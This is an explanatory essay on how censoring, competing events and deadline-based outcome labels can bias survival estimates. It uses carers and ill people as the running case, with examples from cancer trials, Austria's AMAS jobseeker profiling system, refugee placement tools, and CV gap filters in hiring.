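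Suppose a charity follows 100 students, half of whom have care duties. In the first month, before anyone finishes, it loses touch with 30 carers and ten others. Eight of the 20 carers it can still follow finish within a year, as do 32 of the 40 other students. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share who finish within a year is 40 out of 60, or 67%, because students lost before the first finish have no effect on it.

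The charity kept 20 of its 50 carers, so each of them gets a weight of 2.5. It kept 40 of the 50 others, who get a weight of 1.25. The weighted number of finishers is

$$8 \times 2.5 + 32 \times 1.25 = 60,$$

and the estimated completion rate is 60%. The unweighted figure was too high because carers, who finished less often, had mostly disappeared from the calculation. If the charity had counted everyone it lost as a failure, it would have put the carers' completion rate at 16% instead of 40%.

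With only two groups and one date of loss, the charity could reach the same answer by averaging the two groups' completion rates. Weighting is more useful when people have many relevant characteristics and leave at different times. A common version, set out in *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025), keeps the Kaplan–Meier formula but replaces the counts $d_j$ and $n_j$ with sums of weights, updated each time someone has the event.

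Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which people likely to have the event early were also likely to leave early. In the setting with the most censoring, the true share without the event at one time point was 32%. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate averaged 45% with both 100 and 5,000 people, so a larger sample did not reduce the error. The weighted Kaplan–Meier estimate was about two percentage points too high with 100 people and almost exactly right with 5,000. The test favoured the weighted estimate because the researchers used the true chances of remaining under observation, which an analyst would normally have to estimate.

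The weights can't correct for reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose the 30 lost carers were the ones with the heaviest duties, and only six of them finished. The true completion rate would be 54%, but the weighted estimate would still be 60%, because it is based on the assumption that the 20 remaining carers are typical of all 50.

They also work badly when almost everyone in a group has left. If the charity could follow only one carer, she would get a weight of 50, and the estimate would be 90% if she finished and 40% if she did not. If it had lost track of all the carers, it would have nobody to weight. Analysts often cap very large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias.

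*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* also notes that calculating the weights requires data on the people who were lost, which analysts often don't have. Even good data can be out of date. *Trajectories of late-life job insecurity and labor force participation* (2026) used weights in a US study of older people's work histories and later cognitive health, in which 12.0% of eligible participants died and 22.5% dropped out before the final tests. The weights accounted for education, wealth, self-rated health and other characteristics, all measured at the start. Two people with the same answers at the start would therefore get the same weight, even if one later left work to nurse a partner.

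If the weighting succeeds, it recovers the completion rate the charity would have seen had it kept in touch with everyone. But that rate still depends on elapsed time, which includes pauses.

### Evidence that censoring is unequal

*Fair Federated Survival Analysis* (Rahman and Purushotham, 2025) cites earlier studies finding that the health records of minority groups often have shorter follow-up and more censoring. The paper warns that models trained on such records can give biased predictions, and proposes a training method intended to reduce the disparity.

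Cancer trials provide more detailed evidence, because researchers assign patients to treatments at random and publish survival curves for each group. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Association of differential censoring with survival and suboptimal control arms among oncology clinical trials*, examined 146 large trials with significant results on an early measure such as tumour growth. They found unequal censoring between groups in 39 trials (27%). In 24 trials, they classed the imbalance as favouring the control group, which receives the comparison treatment. The comparison treatment was inadequate in 46% of those 24 trials, compared with 20% of trials without an imbalance. This fits with patients leaving when they are disappointed with their treatment, although an association between trials cannot prove why any individual left.

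A lung cancer trial shows how the departures might matter. It found that the drug sotorasib extended the median time before the disease progressed or the patient died to 5.6 months, from 4.5 months with the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. Olivier, Haslam and Prasad (2022), in *Sotorasib in KRASG12C mutated lung cancer*, reconstructed individual records from the published curves and estimated that 16% of the sotorasib arm and 33% of the docetaxel arm were censored in the first six months. In the docetaxel arm, 13.2% of patients never took their assigned drug, compared with 1.2% in the sotorasib arm.

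Olivier and colleagues suggest that the patients who left the docetaxel arm may have been healthier, wealthier or better connected, and sought newer treatments elsewhere. The patients who stayed would then be frailer, making docetaxel look worse than it was. They also describe the opposite possibility, that side effects cause the frailest patients to leave and make a harsh treatment look better. Both explanations are plausible, but neither can be confirmed without the missing outcomes.

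In a melanoma trial, a relatively small number of patients leaving early could have decided the result. Patients received the drug pembrolizumab either before and after surgery or only afterwards. After two years, 72% of the first group were free of relapse and other serious setbacks, compared with 49% of the second. Olivier and Prasad (2024), in *Neoadjuvant followed by adjuvant pembrolizumab in melanoma*, estimated that 17.5% of the first group had been censored within six months, against 11.9% of the second, an excess of about eight patients. When they assumed that eight randomly chosen censored patients in the first group had suffered a setback, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. They called this test conservative, but it assumes the worst about all eight patients, so it shows that the result is fragile without showing that it is wrong.

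Some censoring is the analysts' choice. *Treatment switching in evidence synthesis in oncology* (2026) found that 15 of 28 cancer trials stopped counting some patients for reasons related to a change of treatment, and that published papers often did not report the rules for doing so. An employment office does something similar when it closes a client's file because she takes carer's leave. Anyone who later sees only the closed file will not know why it was closed.

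*Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues, 2026) shows that accounting for unequal censoring can change the recommended decision. The paper tests a model that predicts the five-year risk of recurrence or death from breast cancer, using records of 686 women from a German trial. By five years, 285 had died or had a recurrence and 280 had been censored.

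The trial's design made the censoring unequal. Until December 1986, the researchers randomly assigned some premenopausal women to hormonal treatment. Those who joined later did not receive it, and their records were shorter because follow-up ended for everyone at the same time. At any moment, treated premenopausal women were about half as likely to be censored as untreated ones, while treatment made no difference to censoring among postmenopausal women. Treatment was also related to survival, so the women still being followed were not typical of all 686.

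Farahmand and colleagues compared offering stronger therapy to every woman with offering it only to those whose model-predicted risk was above a threshold. They used net benefit, which counts the women rightly treated and subtracts a penalty for each one treated unnecessarily. For thresholds between 16.2% and 17.9%, using the model had the higher net benefit under the Kaplan–Meier method, while treating everyone had the higher net benefit under the weighted method. The two methods agreed across the rest of the range the researchers considered, from 14% to 23%.

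The weights changed the estimated net benefit by no more than 3.8 women per 1,000, and the researchers did not calculate confidence intervals for this cohort. The case therefore shows that a decision can change when two options are nearly equal, but not how often this happens. The errors could be much larger in their simulations, where the true net benefit was known. The conventional method underestimated net benefit by up to 58%, while correctly specified weights kept the error within 4%. Leaving one of the two relevant characteristics out of the weights raised the error to as much as 23%.

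### Mistakes about who could have had the outcome, and when

An analyst can get wrong results even when nobody is missing, by counting people as candidates for an outcome at times when they could not have had it or when nobody could have recorded it.

The clearest case is a competing event, which prevents the outcome altogether. Suppose ten people are on long-term sick leave. Two die in month 2, four return to work in month 3, and four are still off work in month 6. If the analyst treats the deaths as censoring, eight people remain in the Kaplan–Meier calculation in month 3, and the estimated return rate is four in eight, or 50%. The actual rate is four in ten, or 40%, and the estimate is higher because it in effect counts each person who died as half a return.

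The cumulative incidence function avoids this by multiplying the chance of reaching month 3 alive and still off work (0.8) by the share of those people who then return (0.5), which gives 40%. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* recommends it for hip replacements, where treating patients who have died as censored overstates the risk that an implant will need replacing. The 50% figure estimates how many people would return if nobody died, and it is correct only if those who died would otherwise have recovered like the rest.

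Which events count as competing depends on the outcome. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (2026) gives pregnancy as an example in studies of how long patients take a drug before side effects make them stop. A patient who has already stopped because she is pregnant can't then stop because of side effects. For most outcomes in employment or education, pregnancy is an interruption rather than a competing event. An employer that treated maternity leave as a competing event in a study of promotions would be assuming that no woman who took it could be promoted afterwards.

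Late entry also biases estimates, because it leaves out people who reached the outcome before their records began. Suppose an insurer opens a file only after someone has been ill for three months. Of 100 people who fall ill, 40 recover before then and 30 more recover by month 6. The true six-month recovery rate is 70%, but the insurer has files on only 60 people, of whom 30 recover, so the rate appears to be 50%. The insurer can still use its files to estimate the share of people ill at month 3 who recover by month 6, but not the share of everyone who falls ill. If two groups recover equally fast, the one whose records begin late will appear slower than the one whose records begin on the first day.

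Immortal time bias arises when people can join a group only after going some time without the outcome. For example, the charity might compare students who registered as carers during the course with those who never did. In this example, everyone finishes at the usual rate of 0.12 a month, and care duties don't slow the carers down. If registration opens in month 6 and 30% of the students still on the course register then, 51% of the registered carers will have finished by month 12, compared with 81% of the others.

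This 30-point gap comes entirely from how the charity formed the groups. Anyone who finished in the first six months had no chance to register, so all the fast finishers are in the other group. The charity could avoid this by comparing only students who were still on the course in month 6 and counting time from then, which would give 51% for both groups. If the outcome were unwelcome, such as dropping out, the bias would make the registered carers look better, because none of them could have dropped out before registering.

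The melanoma trial had a related flaw, which Olivier and Prasad call guarantee-time bias. Its protocol assigned an event date of day 84 to every patient who did not start drug treatment after surgery, whatever the reason. Patients whose disease had progressed earlier therefore counted as free of setbacks until day 84. In the group that had the drug first, some setbacks that happened after day 84 could be recorded as happening on that day. Because the real dates are hidden, Olivier and Prasad could not say which group the rule favoured.

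An analyst can also treat later events as if they were known at the start. Suppose every student on the bookkeeping course is ill for one day a month, and the charity trains its model on the total number of sick days each student took before finishing. Someone who finishes in four months has four sick days, and someone who takes 12 months has 12. Sick days then predict finishing time perfectly, but only because students who take longer to finish have more time in which to be ill.

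The charity will not have that total for new applicants. If it uses sick days from their previous job instead, the model will give lower scores to people who have been ill, for a reason unrelated to how they study. To prevent this, the charity should train the model only on sick leave from before the course began.

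## What happens when agencies score people by how soon they find work?

Public employment services have built models on deadline labels to predict how soon each client will find work. They use the predictions to decide how much help to offer, a practice they call profiling. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) report in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* that the United States and Australia introduced such systems in the late 1990s, and that New Zealand and several European countries have since tested or adopted them.

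Most agencies use profiling to identify people at high risk of long-term unemployment early and give them extra help. If the model wrongly scores a carer's pause as difficulty in finding work, she gets more help, though perhaps not the kind she needs. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the Flemish employment service, whose model was more likely to wrongly rate disabled people, older people and people of non-Belgian origin as high-risk. Austria's employment service, the AMS, instead planned to concentrate help on people with middling prospects, so a lower score could bring a client either more help or less.

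### Austria's two targets

The AMS developed its Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System, or AMAS, from the mid-2010s and intended to make it compulsory for advisers to use in January 2021. Clients met its short-term label if they had at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the seven months after registering. The long-term label required 180 days of work within 24 months.

| Group | Rule | Planned support |
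|---|---|---|
| A, high chance | More than 66% likely to meet the short-term target | Little, because the agency expected these clients to find work anyway |
| B, medium chance | Everyone else | Intensive counselling and full access to programmes |
| C, low chance | Less than 25% likely to meet the long-term target | Cheaper counselling from an outside organisation and fewer costly programmes |

AMAS grouped past clients who had the same combination of characteristics and counted how many had met the target. If 40 out of 100 had done so, a new client with that combination scored 40%. The calculation did not include the reasons the other 60 had missed the target. The characteristics included gender, age, nationality, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation and region. They also included days in work and spells of unemployment over the previous four years, so a past interruption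 could lower a score as well as a current one.

Seven months is about 213 days, so anyone who needs 90 days of work has to start by about day 123 and then stay employed. Leah, the jobseeker who looked after her father for six weeks and found a job on day 112, would have met the target with 11 days to spare. If she had looked after him for eight weeks, she would have missed it. She could have paused for well over a year and still met the long-term target. But a client who finds work quickly and then has to give it up because of illness can miss either target.

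A short pause would therefore matter mostly at the boundary between groups A and B, where a lower score brought more help. Lasting illness or years of care could lower someone's score enough to move them from B to C, where they would get less help.

### The coefficient for women and the care variable

The agency published a simplified version of the model as a logistic regression, a formula that adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. The weight for being a woman was −0.14. If a man had a 66% chance of meeting the short-term target, an otherwise identical woman had a chance of about 63%. The formula also had a variable for care duties, which applied only to women.

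Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) record the agency's defence in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. The agency's president said that care duties had minimal impact on men's job prospects in the data, and the agency argued that the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Johannes Kopf, an AMS board member, added that the agency had committed half of its resources to supporting women, and that women were under-represented in group C. Kayser-Bril (2019) reports this reply alongside the objections in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*.

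Critics pointed out that a woman could land in a lower group than a man with the same experience and qualifications, and two legal scholars told Kayser-Bril that this was probably unlawful. The mathematician Paola Lopez argued that the agency had chosen its thresholds for technical reasons unrelated to employment policy. Kayser-Bril also found that the agency had released only two of the 96 models it said it used. Allhutter and colleagues disputed the claim that the system was neutral. They argued that it approximated the current labour market through its designers' choices of data and variables, and treated unemployment as a matter of personal characteristics.

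The agency's claim about men may be accurate on average, but the score may still be wrong for the men who do the most care. A father who looks after a disabled child full-time would get the same score as an otherwise identical man with no care duties. If that score put him in group A, he would lose access to help because the model had no information about the care duties that were holding him back. A woman in his position would get a lower score, but so would a woman whose care duties took a few hours a week, because the published variable recorded care duties only as yes or no.

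The "harsh reality" defence is also about accuracy. It answers the charge that the agency invented a disadvantage, but doesn't address whether 90 days of work in seven months is a good measure of who needs help.

### A test on young jobseekers in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues tested the published model for young adults using survey and administrative records of 678 jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, before AMAS existed. They set aside 30% of these records for testing and checked who had met the short-term target. The long-term target was irrelevant because the agency's rules barred young people from being placed in group C.

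The model misclassified about a third of the test group. Half of the people it rated as high-chance did not meet the target, although the agency's documentation had reported an error rate of 27% for such ratings. It identified only 15% of those who met the target. About two-thirds of the young people in the test group missed the target, so putting everyone in group B would have been about as accurate.

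The errors also differed by sex. Among people who missed the target, the share wrongly rated as high-chance was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. The wrongly rated women would have lost access to support they turned out to need. Among people who met the target, men were more likely than women to receive support they didn't need.

This is the opposite of what critics had expected. One reason is that the agency used a separate model for young people, which gave women a weight of +0.20 instead of −0.14. The young women in the test group did meet the target more often, by nine percentage points, but the model widened this to a 19-point difference in the share rated high-chance. A new logistic regression that the researchers trained on the Viennese data widened it to 30 points. At the 66% cut-off, the harm came from scores that were too high, whereas critics had worried mainly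 about women scoring too low.

Care and illness had the opposite effect on scores. The young-adult model gave care duties a weight of −1.05, again for women only, and health impairment a weight of −0.82. A young mother's weights for sex and care added up to −0.85, compared with zero for a man of the same age. Her lower score would have made her much less likely to be placed in group A and, because group C was closed to her, would have protected her access to help. An older mother could still fall below the lower cut-off and be placed in group C.

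Achterhold and colleagues measured errors only by sex, so their results do not show how often the model was wrong about carers or people in poor health. They also had to define care duties as being a woman with at least one child, because the agency's documents gave no detailed definition.

The finding about women rests on very few cases. The test group had roughly 200 people, and the published error rates imply that the model rated only about 20 of them as high-chance. About ten of those ratings were wrong, nearly all of them for women. The direction of the error fits the model's published weights, but its size could easily differ in a larger sample.

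Adjusting the model's predictions separately for men and women reduced the 19-point difference in high-chance ratings to two points, but the share of high-chance ratings that were correct fell from 50% to 38%. The target remained 90 days of work for everyone, so a woman who missed it because of a pause still counted as someone with poor prospects.

### Did a low chance of work mean that help was wasted?

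The agency's plan also assumed that costly programmes help people with low chances of finding work less than those with medium chances. A forecast of who will find work cannot establish this. A training course may greatly help someone with a 20% chance and do nothing for someone with a 50% chance.

Eppel and colleagues, at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), tested the assumption on people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017. They rebuilt the scoring system, with cut-offs of 55% and 30% instead of 66% and 25%, and used it to sort people into the three groups. They then matched each programme participant with up to four similar people who had not joined a programme that month, and compared how many were in unsubsidised work three years later.

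| Programme | Gain in employment, medium group | Gain in employment, low group |
|---|---|---|
| Training from outside providers | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 5.7 points | 6.5 points |
| Temporary jobs in public and non-profit organisations | 4.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Wage subsidies for private employers (upper estimate) | 18.3 points | 23.9 points |

Only training from outside providers gave a larger gain to the medium group. Eppel and colleagues concluded that moving resources from the low group to the medium group would not produce the efficiency the agency hoped for.

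The wage-subsidy figures are based on the assumption that none of the subsidised workers would have found a job without the subsidy. When the researchers instead compared these workers with people who had started ordinary jobs in the same month, the gain was one point in the medium group and zero in the low group. The true effects probably lie between the two estimates. The results for the other programmes also depend on matching, which can miss unrecorded differences, although the researchers had unusually detailed records, including 15 years of work history.

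The low group contained many older people and people with health problems, and almost two-thirds of its members were long-term unemployed. The agency would therefore have shifted money away from many people whose work had been interrupted by illness, even though most of the programmes helped the low group at least as much as they helped others.

The evaluation also shows how a short deadline can lead an agency to undervalue its own programmes. People on training courses and in temporary public jobs were at first less likely to find regular work, because they spent less time looking for it, but the benefits came later. An agency that judged a course by 90 days of work within seven months would count much of the early drop in people's chances of finding work and little of the later benefit.

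Even this three-year measure counts some interruptions as failures. The main outcome excludes people who have a job but are receiving maternity or childcare allowances on the date of the count. A woman who found work through a programme and then had a baby could be counted as not employed. Eppel and colleagues also used a broader measure that included people temporarily absent from their jobs. This avoids the problem but also counts subsidised work and self-employment.

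Earlier research supports distinguishing between predicting a person's outcome and predicting how much a programme would help them. Eppel and colleagues cite a Kentucky study that found little systematic relationship between people's predicted time on unemployment benefit and how much a compulsory employment programme helped them. In Switzerland, caseworkers who assigned people to programmes did about as well as random assignment, while rules based on how much each person was estimated to gain did significantly better. For someone like Leah, an agency would need to estimate whether a job coach or respite care would help more, which it can't tell from a forecast of her finishing date.

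### The ban and the end of AMAS

The legal dispute was about data protection. On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021 unless the agency had a suitable legal basis by then. It also argued that advisers might rely on the scores so heavily that the system would in effect make automated decisions about people.

The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) overturned that judgment. It relied on a new credit-scoring case in which the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person who receives it relies heavily on it. The lower court had not established how much the AMAS score would influence advisers, so it had to reconsider the case.

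On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the agency and annulled the ban. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court reasoned that advisers had to interview clients before assessing them and could correct the score, and that the software could not overwrite their corrections. The article also reports that people in the low group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training. The planned loss of help was therefore narrower than some of the criticism suggested, but it still included programmes that can matter a great deal to someone returning after a long illness.

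Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the ruling supports the tool's "continued use" and that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. However, VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the agency had already deleted the AMAS data and development work in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. Kopf said the agency would not revive the project because too much time had passed and it would now probably use AI instead of the old regressions.

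AMAS never became compulsory nationwide, so the best evidence on it comes from its documents and from reconstructions. The final ruling settled how much control advisers had over the scores, but not whether the two employment targets treated carers and ill people fairly.

### Placing refugees where they will find work fastest

Resettlement agencies have used a similar target to choose where refugees will live. *Location matching on shaky grounds* (Strasser Ceballos and Kern, 2025) compares the main tools. The Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford and ETH Zurich developed GeoMatch, which the US agency Global Refuge began piloting in 2023. Researchers at Oxford, Lund and Worcester Polytechnic Institute developed Annie Moore, which HIAS, another US agency, began piloting in 2018. In the US, both tools aim to maximise employment 90 days after arrival. The Swiss version of GeoMatch, which the government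 has piloted since 2020, instead uses employment after two, three and four years.

The tools use a model trained on records of earlier refugees to estimate each new arrival's chance of finding a job in every possible location. A second program then assigns families to locations to maximise total or average predicted employment, within the number of places available.

Here the program compares locations as well as people, so a low score does not automatically lead to a worse placement. The placement depends on how much each location changes a person's chance of finding work before the deadline. Suppose Omar and Samira arrive together, Samira has a young baby, and there is one opening in a city with good childcare and one in a small town.

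| Chance of having a job | Omar, city | Omar, town | Samira, city | Samira, town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 90 days | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| After two years | 80% | 65% | 70% | 40% |

With a 90-day target, sending Omar to the city gives an expected 0.54 jobs and sending Samira there gives 0.40, so the program picks Omar. With a two-year target, the totals are 1.20 and 1.35, so it picks Samira. She gains most from the city, but her gain comes after the shorter deadline. These figures are invented, and in real data the location that is best after 90 days may often also be best after two years.

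How a tool combines family members' job chances also affects carers. The US version of GeoMatch maximises the chance that at least one family member finds work, whereas Annie Moore adds up the members' individual chances. Suppose a father has a 60% chance of a job and a mother with care duties has a 10% chance. If another location would raise hers to 30% and leave his unchanged, Annie Moore counts a gain of 0.20 expected jobs. If their chances are independent, GeoMatch counts a gain of eight percentage points, from 64% to 72%. GeoMatch therefore gives less weight to an improvement in a carer's chances when someone else in the family is already likely to find work.

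### Changing what the placement tool maximises

Strasser Ceballos and Kern simulated GeoMatch on German survey data to see how much the choice of target matters. When they assigned refugees to maximise employment, the predicted employment rate was about 98% higher than under the actual assignments. Social integration, which they measured by how often refugees took part in social activities, including contact with locals, rose by only 14%. When they maximised social integration instead, it rose by 56%.

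These gains are a model's predictions, and a model can overstate how much a new location would help someone. Nobody moved the refugees and measured what happened. The comparison is still good evidence that one design choice can change the results a great deal. It is weaker evidence about deadlines, because the researchers changed the kind of outcome and not how long refugees had to achieve it. Comparing placements under 90-day and two-year employment targets, with separate results for carers, would test the effect of deadlines directly.

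*Beyond Proxy Variables*, a later paper by Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern (2025), kept economic integration as the outcome but changed the inputs. It replaced stand-ins such as protected characteristics with factors that migration research has linked to integration and that agencies could ask about on arrival. This made the predictions considerably more accurate and fairer without worsening the resulting placements. Better inputs could help a tool identify people with care duties, but would not give those people more time to find a job.

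### What is known about carers and ill people under the 90-day target

Annie Moore's inputs include children, medical conditions and the urgency of treatment, so its model can learn that people in these circumstances are less likely to have a job after 90 days. The program also checks whether a location offers the services a family needs, which gives sick refugees some protection from a placement chosen for employment alone. The US version of GeoMatch uses sex, age, origin, education and English, but has no direct input for health or caregiving. It would give two otherwise identical women the same predictions even if one had to spend her first three months looking after a sick child.

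Past placements may also skew the predictions. Strasser Ceballos and Kern note that Global Refuge considers mental health when placing people, but that GeoMatch leaves it out. If the agency has often sent people with serious mental health needs to cities with good clinics, those cities may have low employment rates partly because of who was sent there. The model could then underestimate how well other refugees would do there.

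Employer discrimination can have a similar effect on the records. Strasser Ceballos and Kern cite research in Germany, Austria and Sweden in which employers preferred refugee women without children to those with children. A model trained on such hiring decisions would attribute the mothers' slower results to the mothers themselves or to the location, even if the women had been ready to work from the start.

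A 90-day target may therefore give too little weight to people who need time before they can work, but the size of the effect is unknown. In their 2025 review, Strasser Ceballos and Kern found no public results from the pilots of either GeoMatch or Annie Moore. Without those results, outsiders cannot check whether carers and ill people ended up in worse locations, or whether resettlement staff corrected the recommendations (Annie Moore lets staff override its predictions).

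The longer Swiss target shows that the horizon doesn't have to be 90 days, but with a longer one, developers have to wait years for the outcomes. By then, the labour market and the refugees' countries of origin may have changed. Researchers who adapted GeoMatch for the Netherlands proposed predicting a long-term outcome together with a related short-term one. As with the surrogates described earlier, this works only if the short-term outcome relates to the long-term one in the same way for people who pause as for everyone else.

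### Paying providers for quick placements

An agency can create the same incentive without any model by paying outside providers for each client who finds work before a deadline. Suppose a provider earns €2,000 for each client who starts a job within 90 days, and coaching costs €500 per person. Coaching would raise Ana's chance of meeting the deadline from 60% to 90%, which is worth €600 to the provider. Leah has to stop searching for six weeks, so coaching would raise her chance only from 20% to 35%, which is worth €300. The provider would therefore lose money by coaching Leah but not Ana, even if Leah would gain more from it over a full year.

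If the provider can choose its clients, it has a reason to take Ana and turn Leah away, which is the cream skimming described earlier. If it has to accept both, it can keep Leah as a client but offer her very little, which researchers call parking. Ana would bring in an average of €1,200 even if the provider did nothing for her. A fee based only on placements therefore rewards a provider for choosing people who were going to find jobs anyway. In the US training programme that Heckman and colleagues studied, such selection had little effect on overall efficiency, but a carer can still lose her place to someone who will find work sooner.

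Contracts can also have other aims. The outside counselling service that the AMS planned for its low-chance group put personal stability ahead of immediate placement, and offered help with health as well as skills. Eppel and colleagues report that it aimed for employment results at least as good as the agency's own, at a lower cost. A provider asked to put stability first has a reason to start working with a client who is recovering from an illness before she is ready to take a job.

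## How do hiring tools treat a gap in a work history?

Jobseekers who have had help from an employment service still have to pass an employer's screening, and software now does much of the screening. A gap in a CV can count against an applicant in three ways. An employer can set its software to reject anyone with a gap. A model trained on the employer's past hiring decisions, or on how long past employees stayed, can learn to penalise gaps. A language model that rates applicants from their CVs can also mark them down for a gap, even if nobody has instructed it how to treat one.

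### Rules that reject gaps

Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. They found that 48% of employers used work-history gaps of more than six months to filter applicants for middle-skills jobs, which typically need some training after school but not a degree.

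That question went only to employers whose recruitment software ranked or filtered applicants. Of all employers surveyed, 63% had recruitment software, and 94% used it to rank or filter people for middle-skills jobs. If the 94% refers to employers that had the software, about 28% of all employers surveyed used the gap filter. In the Harvard Gazette's *new study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021), Fuller put the figure at half of all US companies. More US employers had the software (75%), but the survey still supports a US figure nearer a third. The employers answered in January and February 2020, so the results are weak evidence of how many use the filter now.

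The filter ignores the reason for the gap. It rejects an applicant who spent seven months recovering from a difficult pregnancy or nursing her husband, however qualified she is, and no recruiter sees her application. US guidance on disability discrimination has used a chatbot with this kind of rule as an example.

The six months also include time spent looking for work. Someone who loses his job and starts applying at once has six months before the filter rejects him. If he first spends four months looking after his mother, he has only two. Once he passes the limit, each rejection makes the gap longer.

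Employers told Fuller and colleagues that they preferred recent experience because they believed people with it had better skills. Yet 94% of those with recruitment software said their process at least sometimes screened out people who could do middle-skills jobs successfully. That figure covers every hiring criterion, so it doesn't show how many good applicants the gap filter removes. The workers surveyed had trouble finding work or enough hours, and 30% of them thought gaps were holding them back. They could not see the software's settings, so their answers are also only a rough guide to the filter's effect.

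### Models trained on past hiring

A model trained on past hiring decisions is trained to predict whether a recruiter said yes or no. If recruiters invited people with gaps to interview less often, the model will give such people lower scores, as long as its inputs include employment dates or anything related to them. This can happen without anyone writing a rule about gaps, and the employer may not know that gaps affect the scores.

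Training a hiring tool on employees' later performance would avoid copying recruiters' decisions, but only for the kinds of people the employer has hired. A company that has rejected applicants with gaps for ten years has almost no record of how such people perform in the job, so it cannot tell from its own data that the filter was a mistake.

Executives at companies that had hired from overlooked groups told Fuller and colleagues that these employees did better than their peers on measures including productivity, quality of work and attendance. This is encouraging, but it is only the executives' opinion, and the groups included veterans, refugees and former prisoners as well as carers. The companies may also have hired unusually strong applicants from these groups.

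### Length of stay as a target

Replacing an employee is expensive, so an employer might train a model to predict who will stay. Barocas and Selbst include longer tenure among their examples of how to define a "good" employee. This target rewards a late departure rather than an early outcome, but interruptions can still lower a person's score.

Suppose a call centre labels past employees by whether they stayed for two years. Everyone leaves for ordinary reasons, such as a better job, at a rate of 0.02 a month. Employees with relatives to look after also leave to give care, at a further rate of 0.01 a month. The shares who stay for two years are

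$$e^{-0.02 \times 24} = 62\% \quad \text{without care duties, and} \quad e^{-0.03 \times 24} = 49\% \quad \text{with them.}$$

The carers were no more likely than other employees to leave because they disliked the job or did it badly. A call centre that wants to predict its vacancies needs the 49% figure, but that figure is misleading if the centre uses length of stay as a proxy for commitment or suitability. Treating departures to give care as censored would bring the estimate to 62% for both groups, provided that those employees would otherwise have stayed as long as the rest.

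A gap may count against someone even if they return to the same employer. Suppose an employee works for 18 months, takes six months out to look after her father, and comes back for another 20 months. If the personnel system opens a new file when she returns, it will show two stays of less than two years and label both as failures. A colleague who leaves for a competitor after exactly two years counts as a success, even though her two stays total 38 months.

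Length of stay is also a censored target, because current employees have not left yet. Suppose the call centre started a recruitment scheme for people returning from care a year ago, and all of them still work there. Their recorded stays cannot exceed 12 months, while other employees have had years to build up longer ones. A model trained on the number of months worked so far will predict short stays for returners, even though none of them has left. Deleting current employees would remove all the returners from the data. The Kaplan–Meier method would use their records correctly, but it could not yet estimate how many returners will stay for two years.

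As in the bookkeeping course example, a model trained on such labels can also mark down people who will never take another break. A father who took three years out when his children were small may get a low score even if the children have since left home.

The same problem can affect how employers judge recruiters. Fuller and colleagues recommend assessing recruiters by how many of their hires leave, how quickly new employees become productive and how fast they advance. This might discourage recruiters from rejecting capable people to save money. But if the employer counts parental leave in those measures, recruiters will also have a reason to avoid anyone likely to take it. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a 2018 study that linked managers' decisions to overrule hiring tests with shorter stays in the job. The managers may have chosen badly, but length of stay alone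 cannot distinguish a bad choice from a good employee who left to care for someone.

### How employers respond to gaps

How strongly a model trained on past hiring penalises gaps depends partly on how strongly recruiters penalised them. Researchers measure the recruiters' penalty by sending employers fictitious applications that differ in only one respect and counting the callbacks, which are invitations to interview or other signs of progress.

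The largest UK test covered 9,022 vacancies between October 2019 and March 2020. Nicks, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention*, describe the trial, which the Behavioural Insights Team ran with government funding. The applicant was always "Sarah Smith", who had nine years of experience, and the jobs ranged from warehouse operative to finance manager. Each employer received one of four versions of her CV, chosen at random:

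- **Unexplained gap:** Her last job ended two and a half years ago. The callback rate was 32.9%.
- **Explained gap:** The dates were the same, but the CV said that she had left to look after her children. The rate was 0.1 percentage points lower.
- **No gap:** She was still in her latest job. The rate was 35.0%.
- **Years instead of dates:** The CV gave the length of each job, such as "4 years", without saying when it began or ended. The rate was 4.8 points higher than with an unexplained gap, or about 37.7%.

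Kristal, Nicks and colleagues analysed the same trial in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*. They report that listing the number of years worked in each job raised callbacks by about 8% compared with the CV without a gap, and by about 15% compared with the CVs that showed a gap.

The 15% result is very unlikely to be due to chance, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The 8% result is less certain. Kristal and colleagues give a p-value of 0.038, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the format made no difference. Nicks and colleagues, using a slightly different calculation, give 0.051, or 0.102 after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither is significant by the usual standard of 0.05.

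The trial did not find a clear penalty for the gap itself. The two-point difference between CVs with and without a gap had a p-value of 0.146 and a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a small advantage for the gap to a penalty of nearly five points. The trial could have missed a moderate penalty but would have detected one that halved callbacks.

This makes it unlikely that the years format worked mainly by hiding the gap. In online follow-up experiments, Kristal and colleagues found that the format helped people remember the applicant's experience better. When the applicant had ten years of experience, people who saw the years format recalled 9.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 for those who saw dates. They also rated the applicant about two points higher on a 100-point scale. The format helped both men and women, and applicants with either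 five or 15 years of experience.

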